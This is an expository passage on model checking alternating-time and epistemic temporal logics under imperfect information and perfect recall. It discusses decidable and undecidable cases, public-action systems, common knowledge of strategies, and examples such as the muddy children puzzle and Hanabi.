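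This formula does not mention knowledge, but the two agents still have to coordinate. Agent 1 must take the same action after all traces that look the same to it. Agent 2's action has to fit agent 1's after each of those traces, which restricts what agent 2 can do after other traces that look the same to agent 2. The restrictions can therefore spread along the same chains of indistinguishable traces as common knowledge.

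If the coalition has only one member, no such chain arises. *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* expresses "agent 1 can keep p true forever" as

νZ. ⋁_α K_1(p ∧ ⋀_β [α, β] Z),

where [α, β]Z means that Z is true after agent 1 does α and the others do β. Agent 1 must have an action α for which it knows that p is true now and that it will be in the same position at the next tick, whatever the others do. "Agent 1 can make p true at some time" is harder to express, because p may become true at different times on traces that look the same to the agent. It may learn only later that p has been true at some point on all of them. The remedy is to change the system so that it records whether p has already been true.

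The problem also becomes decidable if the members of a coalition pool their observations and choose their actions by distributed knowledge, as Dima, Enea and Guelev proved in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*. For example, an arbiter could collect their observations and tell each member what to do. The coalition then behaves like one agent with one information set, which a program can update at every tick.

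### Strategies based on common knowledge

A coalition could instead choose its actions using only what is common knowledge among its members. Each member then takes the same action after any two traces connected by a chain of the members' links. Once the members have agreed on a strategy, each always knows what the others have done.

Acting only on common knowledge prevents some leaks of information. Suppose Alice may inspect Bob's log to check that he followed the plan. The log could reveal private information that his actions depended on. If they depend only on common knowledge, Alice can work out in advance what the log must contain, so she learns nothing new about Bob's situation.

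Model checking ATL with such strategies is undecidable under synchronous perfect recall. The language has no operator C_G and no straightforward way to define one, so the earlier theorem does not apply directly. But if every agent has only one possible action at each moment, each agent has only one strategy, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true at a trace exactly when C_A G p is. The earlier encoding of Turing machines then works with small changes, and the final formula means that the two agents cannot avoid reaching a state that shows the machine has halted.

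Pooled observations and common knowledge each give a coalition a single indistinguishability relation between traces. Only the relation for pooled observations is easy to update at every time step, because common knowledge depends on chains of links between traces that can grow without limit.

Requiring common knowledge has a theoretical advantage. With a suitable definition of bisimulation, two systems satisfy the same formulas of this kind of ATL exactly when they are bisimilar. This equivalence fails for other versions of ATL with imperfect information. However, the bisimulation compares entire histories, and no algorithm can decide whether one exists between two finite systems. For two finite Kripke models, bisimilarity can be decided in polynomial time.

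### When all actions are public

In *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues found a decidable class of systems that includes poker, bridge, the game of battleships and many auctions. In these systems, agents may start with private information, but everyone sees every action. More exactly, if an agent cannot tell two states apart and the agents act differently in them, that agent can tell the resulting states apart.

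The logic used for these systems is ATL*, which allows ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of any linear-time formula, extended with operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge. Model checking this logic under synchronous perfect recall is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Model checking ATL* has the same complexity when all agents see the whole state, so neither the private information nor the knowledge operators raise it.

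The proof uses the fact that two traces can look the same to an agent only if the same actions occurred in both. The initial state and the actions determine the rest of a trace, so any sequence of actions, however long, has at most as many traces as there are initial states. A chain therefore can't reach more traces than there are initial states.

Belardinelli and colleagues define C_A in an unusual way. They relate two traces if a chain of links connects their states at each tick, and the chain may differ from tick to tick. Their relation therefore connects at least as many traces as the usual one, so whatever is common knowledge in their sense is also common knowledge in the usual sense, but not always the reverse. The bound on how many traces a chain can reach also holds for the usual definition.

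### Do the agents know each other's strategies?

The same paper also claims that in the muddy children puzzle, the father can eventually let each child know whether that child is muddy, even if he is allowed to lie. At step i, he announces that someone is muddy if, and only if, child i is muddy. The children can decode this only if they know his strategy. But under the paper's definition of knowledge, a child has to consider traces in which the father makes the same announcements while following another strategy. The children therefore never find out, and the formula that the paper calls true is false. The decidability theorem does not depend on this example.

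Most logics of strategy assume either that agents do not know each other's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, allow any level of knowledge in between. They represent this knowledge as a set of sequences of agents. If the set contains *ba*, then *b* knows *a*'s strategy, and if it contains *aba*, then *a* knows that *b* knows it. If the set contains every sequence of a group's members followed by *a*, then *a*'s strategy is common knowledge in that group.

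They illustrate these levels with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in ascending order. Suppose b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. If a tells c about the 2, b may infer that she holds a 1, since the hint would otherwise be useless at this point. She plays it and c then plays the 2, so one hint has led to two correct moves. b can make this inference only if she knows a's strategy, and a can rely on it only if a knows that b knows the strategy.

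No finite number of levels of nested knowledge is enough for consensus, if consensus means that the chosen value is common knowledge. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's example, it is common knowledge that agents a and b have the inputs 0 and 1. Agent a chooses the smaller value but does not announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice of 0 is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is common knowledge.

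Their language for model checking has "next" as its only temporal operator. Model checking is decidable if the language includes only individual knowledge. A formula of knowledge depth k depends only on sequences of at most k + 2 agents, and the nesting of "next" limits how far ahead it can refer, so a program needs to check only finitely many cases.

With C_G, sequences of every length can matter, and Sierra Miranda and Studer left open whether model checking is decidable. They suggest starting with cases that have a finite description, in which some agents' strategies are common knowledge and only finitely many further sequences belong to the set. Adding "until" would make the problem undecidable, by van der Meyden and Shilov's theorem. For "next" alone, the question still appears to be open.
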